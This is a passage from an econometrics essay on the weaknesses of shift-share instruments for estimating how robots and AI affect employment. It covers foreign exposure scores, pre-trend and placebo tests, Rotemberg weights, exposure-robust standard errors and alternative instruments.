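Many studies of AI lack adoption data and use occupation scores instead. Researchers usually build these scores from descriptions of American jobs and then apply them to other countries, so an accountant has the same score in Chicago, Seoul and Lisbon. An instrument based on foreign exposure then mostly repeats the home measure.

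Suppose clerks have a score of 0.8 and sales staff a score of 0.3. Insurers at home employ 60% clerks and 40% sales staff, while foreign insurers employ equal numbers of each. The industry's exposure is

home: 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.60

abroad: 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.55.

In construction, where most workers have low scores, exposure would be low in both countries. Foreign exposure would predict home exposure very well even if no foreign firm had ever used AI, because both are calculated from the same scores. A high first-stage F-statistic would result from these shared scores and is not evidence that the technology spread in similar ways.

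Using foreign exposure also removes no home influence in this case, because a boom at home can change which firms buy AI but does not change a score based on task descriptions. Other things that affect the same occupations can bias estimates based on these scores, and those are the same whichever country's workforce a researcher uses.

For example, suppose a one-unit higher score raises adoption by 0.4, each unit of adoption changes employment by −0.5, and remote work changes employment by a further −0.1 for each unit of the score. Employment then changes by 0.4 × (−0.5) − 0.1 = −0.3 per unit of the score. Dividing by 0.4 gives an estimated effect of −0.75, which is 50% larger in magnitude than the true effect of −0.5. Foreign exposure based on the same scores also gives −0.75, because it is related to adoption and to remote work in the same proportion.

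Remote work is a realistic example. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) use 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and find that occupations exposed to generative AI are also much more likely to suit remote work. When they examine each factor separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in either predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. They conclude that it is too early to blame AI for the decline in junior hiring. An instrument for American jobs built from Australian exposure would not separate the two factors, because they overlap in both countries.

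Danish data show how far AI exposure and adoption can diverge. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) matches an official survey of firms' AI use to monthly payroll records. It compares each firm with its own earlier employment trend because adopters were already larger and had more workers in exposed occupations. By late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 was 11% lower, relative to trend, than at firms that had not adopted it. The gap came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, and from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

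Industries with high AI exposure also lost jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to adoption. If the rest had other causes, a study using exposure as its instrument would estimate the effect of adoption at about four times its true size. AI could still have caused some of the remaining loss, for instance if firms without it lost customers to firms that used it.

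Exposure scores that differ by country would make foreign exposure more than a copy of the home measure. The *Global Automation Atlas* uses such scores and finds that tasks in low-income countries are disproportionately exposed to technology that replaces workers, while the pattern in middle-income countries is more mixed. It also finds more of this exposure in countries with weaker regulatory institutions. Weak institutions can affect employment independently of automation, so comparisons between countries can confuse the two effects. A score from a very different economy may also be a poor predictor of adoption at home.

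### A technology released almost everywhere at once

A lag works best when the source country is several years ahead, but companies release new AI models in most countries at the same time. Firms in a leading country therefore rarely have access to better technology than firms elsewhere.

Countries still adopt AI at different rates. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 26% to 36% in six European countries, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026). *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) attributes an important share of the gaps to differences in countries' workers and firms. A country may be ahead because it has more graduates or more large companies, and either could also affect its jobs.

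If Danish insurers find a use for AI before American ones do, their early adoption may still predict which American industries will follow. It is much weaker evidence that the technology itself caused the difference in timing, because American insurers could have bought the same tools on the same day.

For the United States, the order of adoption is also reversed. Acemoglu and Restrepo chose source countries that were ahead of it in robotics, but American firms are now more likely to use AI than firms in all but a handful of European countries. Using the United States as the source country for Europe would fix the order, but it would mean relying on the country that supplies much of Europe's AI and owns many European companies.

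One concern is that countries may copy one another's adoption, which would let home conditions affect the foreign adoption used as the instrument. An experiment by Ursel Baumann and colleagues, described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Who Cares When Foreigners Adopt AI?*, found little sign of such copying. In late 2025, the researchers asked 3,300 firms in 12 EU countries to estimate how many similar firms had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. They then told a random half of the firms the actual figures.

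Most firms had underestimated AI adoption by other firms. Firms that learned the actual level planned to devote 10.13% of their investment to AI over the next year, compared with 8.33% among the others. The increase came from firms that had underestimated adoption by domestic competitors, while information about foreign firms made no apparent difference.

This supports the view that adoption in different European countries moves together because firms respond to the same technology. The experiment measured plans and tested only the effect of information, so foreign adoption could still influence home firms through prices, shared owners or customer demands. The results also suggest why the first stage might be weak. If firms mainly copy domestic competitors, an early success in one country can speed up adoption across an industry there without affecting the same industry elsewhere.

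Even where a lead exists, the data rarely go back far enough for researchers to use it. The Danish survey has asked about AI only since 2022, so the earliest adopters Bonin and colleagues could identify started in 2023. The American survey Huang used has AI figures for 2018, 2019 and 2021, all before ChatGPT.

When a technology is released on the same date across countries, researchers can look for differences in timing between firms. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, study GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, at 5,414 multinational companies that employ 38% of American programmers. Companies review their software purchases on schedules set in advance. Copilot launched just before a review at some companies and long before one at others, and this timing affected when each company adopted Copilot.

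Early adopters were larger and had been hiring more workers before the launch, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Among companies whose reviews led them to adopt, Copilot reduced quarterly technical hiring by 29% after one year. The fall was concentrated in junior jobs that involve a lot of coding. Total technical employment did not change noticeably.

This instrument does not need foreign data, but it requires that review dates be unrelated to hiring plans. It also estimates the effect only for companies that adopt because a review is due. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* bases its instrument on another difference between firms, their historical hiring links with universities.

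### Services, suppliers and owners across borders

Economically distant countries are harder to find for studies of AI than for studies of robots. A robot in Korea affects American workers mainly through the goods it helps to make, while a programmer in India who uses AI can take over American work within hours because no goods need to be shipped. If Indian contractors adopt AI and win orders from American software firms, a study that uses Indian adoption as an instrument would count the lost American jobs as an effect of AI adoption in America. If American firms respond by outsourcing more routine work and hiring more designers, the bias could go the other way.

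Data on trade in goods would not capture this link. A researcher needs data on trade in services by industry, and even those may not record work that moves between offices of the same company.

European adoption of AI can also affect American jobs through the companies that supply it. When European firms subscribe to American AI services, they support jobs at American AI companies, even if American customers buy nothing. An instrument based on European adoption would then make AI look less harmful to American jobs, especially in places like San Francisco and Seattle, which have high exposure in Huang's data. Huang found larger losses after excluding the most exposed zones, which fits this explanation, although the change from −7.5 to −9.0 is well within the margin of error.

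Common ownership may matter more for software than for machines. A manufacturer has to install robots plant by plant, but a company can give staff in thirty countries access to the same AI assistant with one contract. Such decisions could affect many technical workers, because American programmers are concentrated in the multinationals that Raymond and Dillon study. If an American parent company buys AI for all its offices because it has trouble finding programmers in Seattle, its Irish subsidiary counts as a foreign adopter, and the instrument then includes a response to the American labour market.

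Measuring adoption as a share of firms limits this problem. Most European firms are small and domestically owned, so a few thousand foreign subsidiaries have little influence on the average. Measures that count workers or spending better indicate how much AI an industry uses, but they give large multinationals much more weight, which makes the foreign data more likely to reflect conditions in the home country.

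### What a better instrument would need

Researchers can replace foreign exposure scores with foreign adoption only if they know which industries use AI in each country. Some of the largest datasets lack this information. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, for example, estimates that about one in six people worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025, but it does not break this estimate down by industry. The table compares the main kinds of data for building an instrument.

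| Data | What they measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| EU survey of enterprises | Share of firms using AI, by country and industry | Does not show how much each firm uses it |
| American Annual Business Survey | Share of firms using each of five technologies, by industry | AI figures end before ChatGPT |
| Survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues | AI use and its reported effects in four countries | Nearly 6,000 executives, too few for narrow industries in each country |
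| Worker surveys in Bick and colleagues | AI use at work in the United States and Europe | Large national gaps partly reflect who works there |
| Microsoft usage data | Share of people using generative AI | No link to industries |
| Job postings | Demand for workers with AI skills | Misses firms that use AI without advertising for it |

The EU survey is the most suitable of these because it covers many countries and industries with one questionnaire. Adding countries reduces the noise from national events but does not add industries, so an instrument that averages 30 countries still has only 27 different shifts. If those 27 industries were equally important, the correlation between random shifts and an unrelated trend would typically differ from zero by about 0.20, only slightly less than with the 19 industries in the robot data. Using more detailed industries would help more than adding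 countries.

A better measure would also record how intensively firms use AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives who regularly used it averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Once most firms in an industry use some AI, the share of adopters can hardly rise, even if those firms use it much more. If the share rose from 85% to 90% in software and from 20% to 40% in retail, the measured increase would be four times as large in retail. Yet software firms may have gone from asking occasional questions to delegating whole projects, while retailers only tried out a chatbot.

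Hiring Lab (2024) found that, in line with global trends, Australian job postings mentioned generative AI less often than expected in fields such as accounting and insurance, and more often than expected in fields such as architecture and scientific research. This pattern looks promising for prediction, since foreign postings may contain information about demand for AI that an exposure score would miss. But if the same sectors lead everywhere, a shock to one of them would coincide with high adoption in every country.

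Subtracting adoption rates in one group of countries from those in another removes only part of that problem. Suppose AI adoption among insurers is 60% in fast-adopting countries and 20% in slow-adopting ones, while among builders it is 15% and 5%. The difference is 40 points for insurers and 10 for builders. If a worldwide boom had added 5 points to insurers' adoption in both groups, the subtraction would remove it. Insurance would still have the larger difference because AI suits it better. Remote work also suits insurance better, so if remote work reduced American insurance jobs, the instrument would predict those losses.

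The regression must therefore also control for how suitable each region's jobs were for remote work before the pandemic, and for other shocks to office work, such as higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. These controls can make the estimate less precise. If the instrument and suitability for remote work are correlated at 0.9 across regions, only 19% of the instrument's variation remains after controlling for remote work, and the standard error more than doubles. Researchers should calculate the first-stage F-statistic with these controls included, because a high value without them may mostly reflect that office jobs generally involve computers.

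The European data from 2021 are now old enough to serve as a lagged instrument in studies of employment in 2026, but they cover earlier technologies, including autonomous vehicles and image recognition in factories. Researchers would first have to check whether the industries that used those tools in 2021 also took up generative AI. If the ranking of industries by AI use changed substantially, the 2021 figures would predict recent adoption poorly, but they could help separate the effects of older AI from those of generative AI. Jaeger and colleagues' two-instrument method requires such a change.

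## How the assumption is tested, and how certain the estimates are

No test can prove the exclusion restriction, because it concerns causes of employment that nobody has measured. Researchers can try to recover those causes by subtracting the estimated effect of adoption from the outcome, but the remainder is always uncorrelated with the instrument. The instrumental-variable estimate is the one value of the effect that makes the covariance between the instrument and the remainder exactly zero, so checking for a correlation won't reveal a problem even when the estimate is badly wrong.

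Researchers can still look for signs of particular failures. A failed check is a good reason to distrust an instrument, but passing rules out only the failures that the check could have detected and that were large enough to show up in the data.

### Trends before the technology arrived

If exposed regions were already losing jobs before robots spread, something other than robots was probably responsible. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore check whether exposure to robots in 1993–2007 is associated with changes in employment and wages in 1970–1990. The table compares these earlier changes with the later ones. All figures are scaled to 14 years and expressed per robot per thousand workers in the European exposure measure, with standard errors in brackets.

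| Commuting zones | Employment rate, 1970–1990 (points) | Employment rate, 1990–2007 (points) | Wages, 1970–1990 | Wages, 1990–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, larger zones count more | +0.01 (0.07) | −0.45 (0.06) | +0.15% (0.24) | −0.88% (0.13) |
| Without the most exposed 1% | −0.16 (0.17) | −0.57 (0.14) | +0.57% (0.45) | −0.78% (0.27) |
| All, each zone counts equally | −0.22 (0.15) | −0.52 (0.12) | −0.10% (0.36) | −0.93% (0.21) |

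None of the earlier changes is statistically significant. In the main version, the 95% confidence interval for the earlier employment trend runs from −0.13 to +0.14, so an earlier decline continuing at the same pace could explain at most about 30% of the later fall.

The other versions are less reassuring. With zones weighted equally, the estimate for the earlier period is about two-fifths of the estimate for the later one, and its confidence interval extends to −0.51, almost as large as the later effect. With a standard error of 0.15, the test would miss a true trend of −0.3 about half the time.

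Even a precise test can detect only causes that were already at work before 1990. It is good at detecting a slow industrial decline, but it cannot detect a shock that began in the 1990s, such as the surge in Chinese imports.

### Balance and placebo tests

A balance check tests whether exposed and unexposed regions differed before the technology spread. Acemoglu and Restrepo found significant differences in only three characteristics: the share of workers in manufacturing, the share in light manufacturing, and the share of manufacturing workers who were women. Wages and employment rates in 1990 were almost the same. The regression can control for measured differences, as theirs does. But regions with more factories may also differ in ways that nobody measured, such as how well their workers can switch to other jobs.

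A study that relies on the shifts should also check balance across industries. The industries that bought the most robots should not have differed beforehand from the others in wages, workers' ages or anything else that could affect later employment. With 19 industries, only very large differences would be statistically significant.

A placebo outcome is one that a rival explanation would change but the technology would not. If factories in exposed zones were failing for general reasons, industries with few robots should have lost jobs there too. Acemoglu and Restrepo find no significant losses in those manufacturing industries. This is evidence against a general collapse, but a shock that hit only the industries with many robots could still explain the job losses. Good placebo outcomes are hard to find in local data because laid-off factory workers spend less, so shops and builders lose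 business whether robots or something else caused the layoffs.

Another check uses places or firms where the instrument should not affect adoption, as the French study did with firms that had never imported a robot. Data from many countries allow a rough version of this check. *The Rise of Robots and the Fall of Routine Jobs* (de Vries, Gentile and colleagues, 2020) covers 19 industries in 37 countries between 2005 and 2015, using instruments that measure how suitable each industry's work is for robots. In its estimates, robots reduced the share of workers in routine manual jobs in high-income countries, but not in emerging economies. If such jobs had been disappearing from these industries everywhere for other reasons, one would expect their share to fall in both groups.

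The comparison is imperfect because emerging economies also had robots, though fewer per worker. By 2015 Chinese carmakers had about 50,000, slightly more than German carmakers, but only 7 per thousand workers, compared with 50 in Germany.

### Agreement between source countries

Many studies repeat their estimates with different source countries. If Danish and Italian adoption produce the same estimate, the result is probably not due to something peculiar to Denmark. But both countries experience the same world shocks, which could bias both estimates.

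In the earlier numerical example, if two source countries respond equally to common demand, the estimate from each would be −0.34 instead of the true effect of −0.5. An overidentification test, which checks whether the estimates differ, would not detect this bias, however large the sample. If one country did not respond to common demand and the other responded twice as strongly as before, the estimates would be −0.50 and −0.23, and the test could detect the problem.

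Similar results from different source countries are more convincing when world shocks affected those countries differently. Antón and colleagues got similar results with South Korea and Sweden, but both countries exported cars, so the similarity is weak evidence against a boom in world car sales as the explanation.

### Which industries drive the estimate

A shift-share estimate is a weighted average of simpler estimates that each use a single industry's employment share as the instrument. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend reporting the weights, which economists call Rotemberg weights after the economist Julio Rotemberg. If sₖ is industry k's share of local employment and gₖ is its shift, then

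estimate from industry k = Cov(sₖ, Y) / Cov(sₖ, R)

weight of industry k = gₖ × Cov(sₖ, R) / (sum of the same product over all industries).

The weights add up to one. They can be negative, for instance if regions with many textile workers adopted fewer robots than average.

Suppose the product of shift and covariance is 4.0 for cars, 0.8 for metal products and 0.2 for textiles. The weights are then 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. If an unmeasured shock makes the estimate from cars too low by 0.2, the overall estimate is too low by 0.16. The same error in the estimate from textiles would lower the overall estimate by only 0.008. A critic should therefore examine the industries with the largest weights most closely.

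In studies of robots, that industry is carmaking. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, it had 38% of existing industrial robots, compared with 15% in electronics, 10% in plastics and chemicals, and 7% in metal products. Its weight in their main regressions is larger, at 50% to 90%, because car plants are concentrated in a few places.

The separate employment estimates for carmaking and for other industries, −0.46 and −0.37 points, do not differ significantly (p = 0.42). But the second estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.60 to −0.14, so the effect outside carmaking could be larger than the effect within it or less than a third as large.

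For wages, the evidence from other industries is weaker. The estimated falls are 0.91% in carmaking and 0.72% in other industries. When the study splits the period in 2000, they are 1.49% and 1.14%, but the 1.14% estimate has a standard error of 0.74, so it could be due to chance. Other checks, such as leaving out Detroit, do not change the results much, but dozens of smaller places also depend on car plants.

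### Robots and disability insurance

*Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, released in July 2026, is a useful test case because it lags both components of its instrument and reports the weights in full. The study covers applications for Social Security Disability Insurance, the federal programme for workers whose health prevents them from working, in 557 commuting zones between 2004 and 2016. The instrument combines employment shares from 1970 with European robot adoption between 1994 and 2004.

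One more robot per thousand workers lowered yearly applications by 8.2 per 100,000 working-age residents, with a standard error of 2.8. Applications fell by 13 per 100,000 among people aged 55 to 64 and by 17 among women of that age. By the study's calculation, robots prevented about 35,000 applications a year, worth $3.4 billion in expected benefits and medical costs. Robots may have made work less physically demanding or helped older workers keep their jobs.

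The study also reports a pre-trend test, using the change in applications between 1994 and 2003. The estimate is +2.5 per 100,000, which is not significant, but it is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.6. A decline at the later pace would have given about −6 over those nine years, which is inside the confidence interval of −8.5 to +13.5. For applications overall, the test can't rule out that the whole later decline continued a trend from before 2004. The test is much more informative for women aged 55 to 64, because a decline at their later pace would have given about −12.5, which is outside the confidence interval of −4 to +7.

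Carmaking has a Rotemberg weight of 1.30, and the other 18 industries together have a weight of about −0.30. In effect, the study compares zones that make cars with zones that do not. The estimate hardly changes when the regression controls for growth in local car employment (−8.7) or allows a separate trend for each quarter of zones, ranked by how many car workers they had in 1970 (−8.8). Neither control is decisive, because robots themselves may have changed car employment, and the most car-dependent quarter still includes both Detroit and places with a few parts suppliers.

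The results also depend on the years the study compares. The table gives the estimated change in applications since 2004 for different end years.

| End year | Applications per 100,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | +5.0 | 2.7 |
| 2014 | −2.3 | 3.1 |
| 2015 | −5.8 | 2.6 |
| 2016 | −8.2 | 2.8 |
| 2019 | −7.5 | 2.7 |

Employment follows a similar pattern. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.19 percentage points between 2004 and 2007 but raised it by 0.20 points between 2013 and 2016. The study attributes this change to robots displacing workers early on and later helping them stay employed. But American carmaking recovered for several years after collapsing in 2008 and 2009, and that recovery would have raised employment and reduced disability claims in car regions even without robots. The study finds a similar fall in applications, 7.3 per 100,000,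 when it uses only 2004–2007 and 2013–2016. Those periods exclude the recession but include part of the recovery.

As a further check, the study replaces robots with the share of local workers in routine jobs, and uses a different instrument for that share. Applications again fall. The study presents this as independent corroboration, but robots reduced applications more among men, while routine employment reduced them more among women. This difference makes it less likely that both estimates reflect the same effect of automation.

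### Why similar regions are not independent observations

Standard errors depend on how many independent pieces of information a study contains. Most regional studies allow for correlation between commuting zones in the same state but treat zones in different states as independent. But a jump in fuel prices affects car-making towns in both Kentucky and Michigan, so those towns are not independent.

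In *Shift-Share Designs*, Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2019) took actual changes in employment and wages in 722 American commuting zones between 2000 and 2007, and actual employment shares in 396 manufacturing industries. They replaced the shifts with random numbers 30,000 times, creating a new sample each time. Random numbers have no effect on jobs, so a test at the 5% level should find a significant effect in about 5% of the samples.

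| Outcome | Significant results, ordinary standard errors | Significant results, allowing for links within states |
|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | 48.5% | 38.1% |
| Manufacturing employment rate | 55.7% | 44.8% |
| Non-manufacturing employment rate | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| Average weekly wage | 47.3% | 34.2% |

For the employment rate, the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.00 across samples, but the typical standard error was 0.92, even after allowing for correlation within states. The estimates were centred on zero, so the method was unbiased, but it made chance results look far more certain than they were.

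This happens because the error term also has a shift-share structure. It contains every unmeasured shock to every industry, and these shocks affect each region in proportion to its employment shares. Regions with similar industries therefore have similar errors as well as similar exposure. If every region had only one industry, researchers could correct for this by treating all regions with the same industry as a single group. Adão and colleagues extend this idea to regions with a mixture of industries. Their method widens the confidence intervals in the China study by Autor and colleagues by 23% to 66%, but the effects remain significant.

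Borusyak and colleagues reach much the same result by turning the regional regression into an industry regression, so a study of robots in 722 zones becomes a regression with 19 observations. They remove the influence of the controls from the outcome and the treatment, average each by industry in the same way as ē earlier, and use the shifts as the instrument. The estimate is identical to the regional one, but the standard errors and the first-stage F-statistic reflect the number of industries. Economists call such standard errors exposure-robust.

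This correction is necessary when a study relies on as-good-as-random shifts. Park notes that the problem does not arise if the shares themselves are exogenous. However, exogenous shares are the less plausible justification for robot studies.

Nineteen observations can also amount to far fewer if one industry dominates. A common measure is

effective number of shifts = 1 / (sum of squared weights).

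If 19 industries have equal weights, the effective number is 19. If one industry instead has a weight of 0.4 and the other 18 split the remaining 0.6 equally, each of the 18 has a weight of 0.033. The squared weights then sum to 0.16 + 18 × 0.0011 = 0.18, so the effective number is 1 / 0.18, or about 5.6. The typical chance correlation between random shifts and an unrelated trend rises from 0.24 to nearly 0.5.

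In *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, carmaking accounts for 72% of the total weight when negative weights are counted as positive, and the effective number of industries is about two. The first-stage F-statistic of 2,256 is misleading here because it only shows that regions with car plants had high exposure on both measures, which was already clear.

Exposure-robust standard errors do not solve this problem, because they are justified only when there are many shifts and none dominates. Adão and colleagues found that their own method also produces too many significant results when there are few industries or one is much larger than the rest, though fewer than the usual methods do. In the disability study, exposure-robust standard errors were far smaller than those that allow for correlation within states. The study sensibly treats this as a sign that the exposure-robust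 errors understate the uncertainty, and does not rely on them.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also calculated exposure-robust standard errors, which did not differ systematically from their usual ones. They suggest this is because their controls for Chinese imports, manufacturing and routine jobs already remove the most important industry shocks. That is plausible, but the similarity is only limited reassurance because carmaking has so much weight in their regressions.

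### Reporting results when the assumption fails slightly

Confidence intervals, however well calculated, assume that the instrument is valid. Timothy Conley, Christian Hansen and Peter Rossi proposed a way to drop that assumption in 2012. The method adds a direct effect of the instrument to the outcome equation:

Y = a + bR + γZ + e.

The exclusion restriction says that γ is zero. The data cannot reveal γ, so the researcher chooses a plausible range for it and calculates b for each value:

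b = (effect of Z on Y − γ) / (effect of Z on R).

"Robots and Jobs", used here as an example, estimates that the effect of Z on Y is −0.448 points and the effect of Z on R is 1.15. The confidence interval for the pre-1990 trend extended to roughly 0.14 in either direction, which is one guide to a plausible range for γ. As an approximation, the intervals below all use the published standard error of 0.09.

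| Assumed direct effect (γ) | Effect of one American robot per thousand workers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| +0.14 | −0.51 | −0.69 to −0.33 |
| 0 | −0.39 | −0.57 to −0.21 |
| −0.14 | −0.27 | −0.45 to −0.09 |
| −0.25 | −0.17 | −0.35 to +0.01 |

If γ may lie anywhere between −0.14 and +0.14, the interval runs from −0.69 to −0.09, which is much wider than the published one but still excludes zero. The result stops being significant only when γ reaches about −0.25, which would mean that more than half of the association between exposure and employment was unrelated to American robots.

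A researcher who thinks small values of γ are more likely than large ones can give γ a probability distribution instead of a range. A distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.07 adds (0.07 / 1.15)² to the variance of the estimate. The standard error rises from 0.09 to 0.11, and the interval becomes −0.60 to −0.17.

By the same calculation, the disability estimate would lose statistical significance if a direct effect accounted for about a third of the association between the instrument and applications. Huang's estimate of the effect of AI on American employment would lose significance if the direct effect's share were about a fifth.

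The result is only as reliable as the range chosen for γ. A range based on earlier trends could be too narrow, because conditions after 1990 may have been worse than those trends suggest. But the method makes disagreements more specific, because a critic has to say how large the direct effect might be and what could cause it.

### Instruments that fail for different reasons

Changing the source country does not remove the main weakness of foreign adoption as an instrument. Comparing its estimates with those from instruments that have different weaknesses is a more demanding check.

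| Instrument | What it uses | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign adoption | Robots or AI in the same industries abroad | World shocks to those industries |
| Technical feasibility | How much of an industry's work machines can do | Other technologies and offshoring affect the same work |
| Robot costs | Prices of Japanese robots outside the home country | World demand for robots changes prices, and better robots cost more |
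| Patent examiners | Whether an application happened to reach a lenient examiner | A patent helps a company without any change in adoption |
| AI research nearby | Distance to universities strong in AI | Such places attract skilled workers and new companies anyway |

de Vries and colleagues use two measures of technical feasibility that Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels developed. One is the share of an industry's American working hours in 1980 that belonged to occupations in which robots could do at least some of the work by 2012. The other measures how much an industry's occupations in 1980 involved reaching and handling, compared with other physical tasks. Later demand cannot have changed either measure, because the job data predate most robots.

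Both measures give an industry the same value in every country, so with 19 industries each measure has at most 19 different values. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that the measures may be related to other changes over time. Work that a robot can do may also be suitable for a computer-controlled machine tool or for a cheaper factory abroad.

Carmaking and metal manufacturing have the most replaceable work, while textile and food manufacturing have the most reaching and handling. A shock to car plants would therefore affect an estimate based on replaceable work much more than one based on reaching and handling, so comparing the two estimates is useful. Comparing estimates based on replaceable work and European robot adoption is less useful. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that these two measures are closely associated across industries, so the estimates would share many of the same biases.

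Adachi (2023), in *Robots and Wage Polarization*, uses the cost of robots instead of their number. Japanese manufacturers record sales by country and by task, such as welding. Adachi matched these tasks to 324 American occupations by searching an official job database, then calculated how much the price of the robots matched to each occupation changed between 1992 and 2007. He excluded the prices American buyers paid and removed changes that affected all robots sold to a given country. Much as Hausman did for cereal, he assumes that demand shocks differ between countries, so price changes that countries share reflect costs in Japan.

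A 10% fall in robot costs was associated with 1.2% lower wages, and the losses were concentrated in production and transportation jobs. Other routine jobs, service jobs and professional jobs showed almost no effect. The cost changes were unrelated to wage growth between 1970 and 1990.

The main difficulty is accounting for changes in robot quality. Before Adachi's adjustments, the average price of robots for production jobs rose slightly, probably because the robots improved. A robot that costs 10% more but does twice the work is effectively cheaper for an employer, yet the price data show an increase. Adachi uses an economic model to separate changes in quality from changes in price, so his later results depend on that model as well as on the prices.

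It is useful to compare cost and adoption instruments because a worldwide boom can bias them in opposite directions. A boom makes robots look less harmful when the instrument is based on adoption. If the boom also raises robot prices, high prices will coincide with plentiful jobs, so an instrument based on cost will make robots look more harmful.

In the earlier example, suppose the instrument is the cheapness of robots, which equals t − 0.3d, where t is technical progress and d is common demand. Its covariance with home adoption is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and its covariance with the other causes of employment is −0.3 × 0.4 = −0.12. The bias is therefore −0.12 / 0.85, or −0.14, and the estimate is −0.64. The adoption instrument gave −0.34, so the true effect of −0.5 lies between the two estimates. It lies between them only if higher demand makes robots more expensive. If large orders let manufacturers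 cut their costs, both estimates understate the harm robots do.

Patent examiners provide variation that is closer to random. Within a technical field, patent offices often assign applications without regard to their quality, and some examiners approve many more than others. A researcher can compare AI inventors who got a lenient examiner with those who got a strict one, a difference unrelated to world demand for cars or insurance. But the instrument predicts who owns a patent, not who uses AI, and a patent can itself help a company hire by attracting investors or keeping rivals out.

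Instruments based on nearby AI research, by contrast, can predict adoption well, because companies near strong computer science departments find it easier to hire AI specialists. But university towns also have more graduates, start-ups and public money, which may affect jobs regardless of AI. One placebo test replaces AI research with research in an unrelated field, such as veterinary science. If closeness to a strong veterinary school predicts the same changes in jobs, the AI instrument reflects the benefits of universities in general.

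If veterinary science has no effect, that general explanation becomes less likely, but a narrower one remains possible, because many American veterinary schools are in farming states while much AI research takes place near technology companies. Statistics or electrical engineering would be a harder test, since those departments are more often in the same places as AI research.

When instruments with unrelated weaknesses give similar estimates, a critic has to explain each error separately, and the errors would also have to be of similar size. That is much harder to believe than a single world shock affecting several European instruments. However, the estimates have to measure the same outcome. Adachi studied wages by occupation, de Vries and colleagues studied the mix of jobs within industries, and Acemoglu and Restrepo studied employment by region. All three find losses in routine production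 work, but the first two do not confirm the size of the regional estimate because they measure different outcomes.

Disagreement between two instruments is harder to interpret, because each gives most weight to the employers whose adoption it changes. Lower robot prices may mainly lead small metalworking firms to automate, while European adoption mainly predicts adoption by large carmakers. If the two estimates differ, one instrument may be invalid, or robots may affect the two kinds of employer differently. Computing both estimates within a single industry would help to distinguish these explanations. If the gap disappears, it probably arose because robots affect industries differently. If it remains, at least one of the instruments becomes more suspect.
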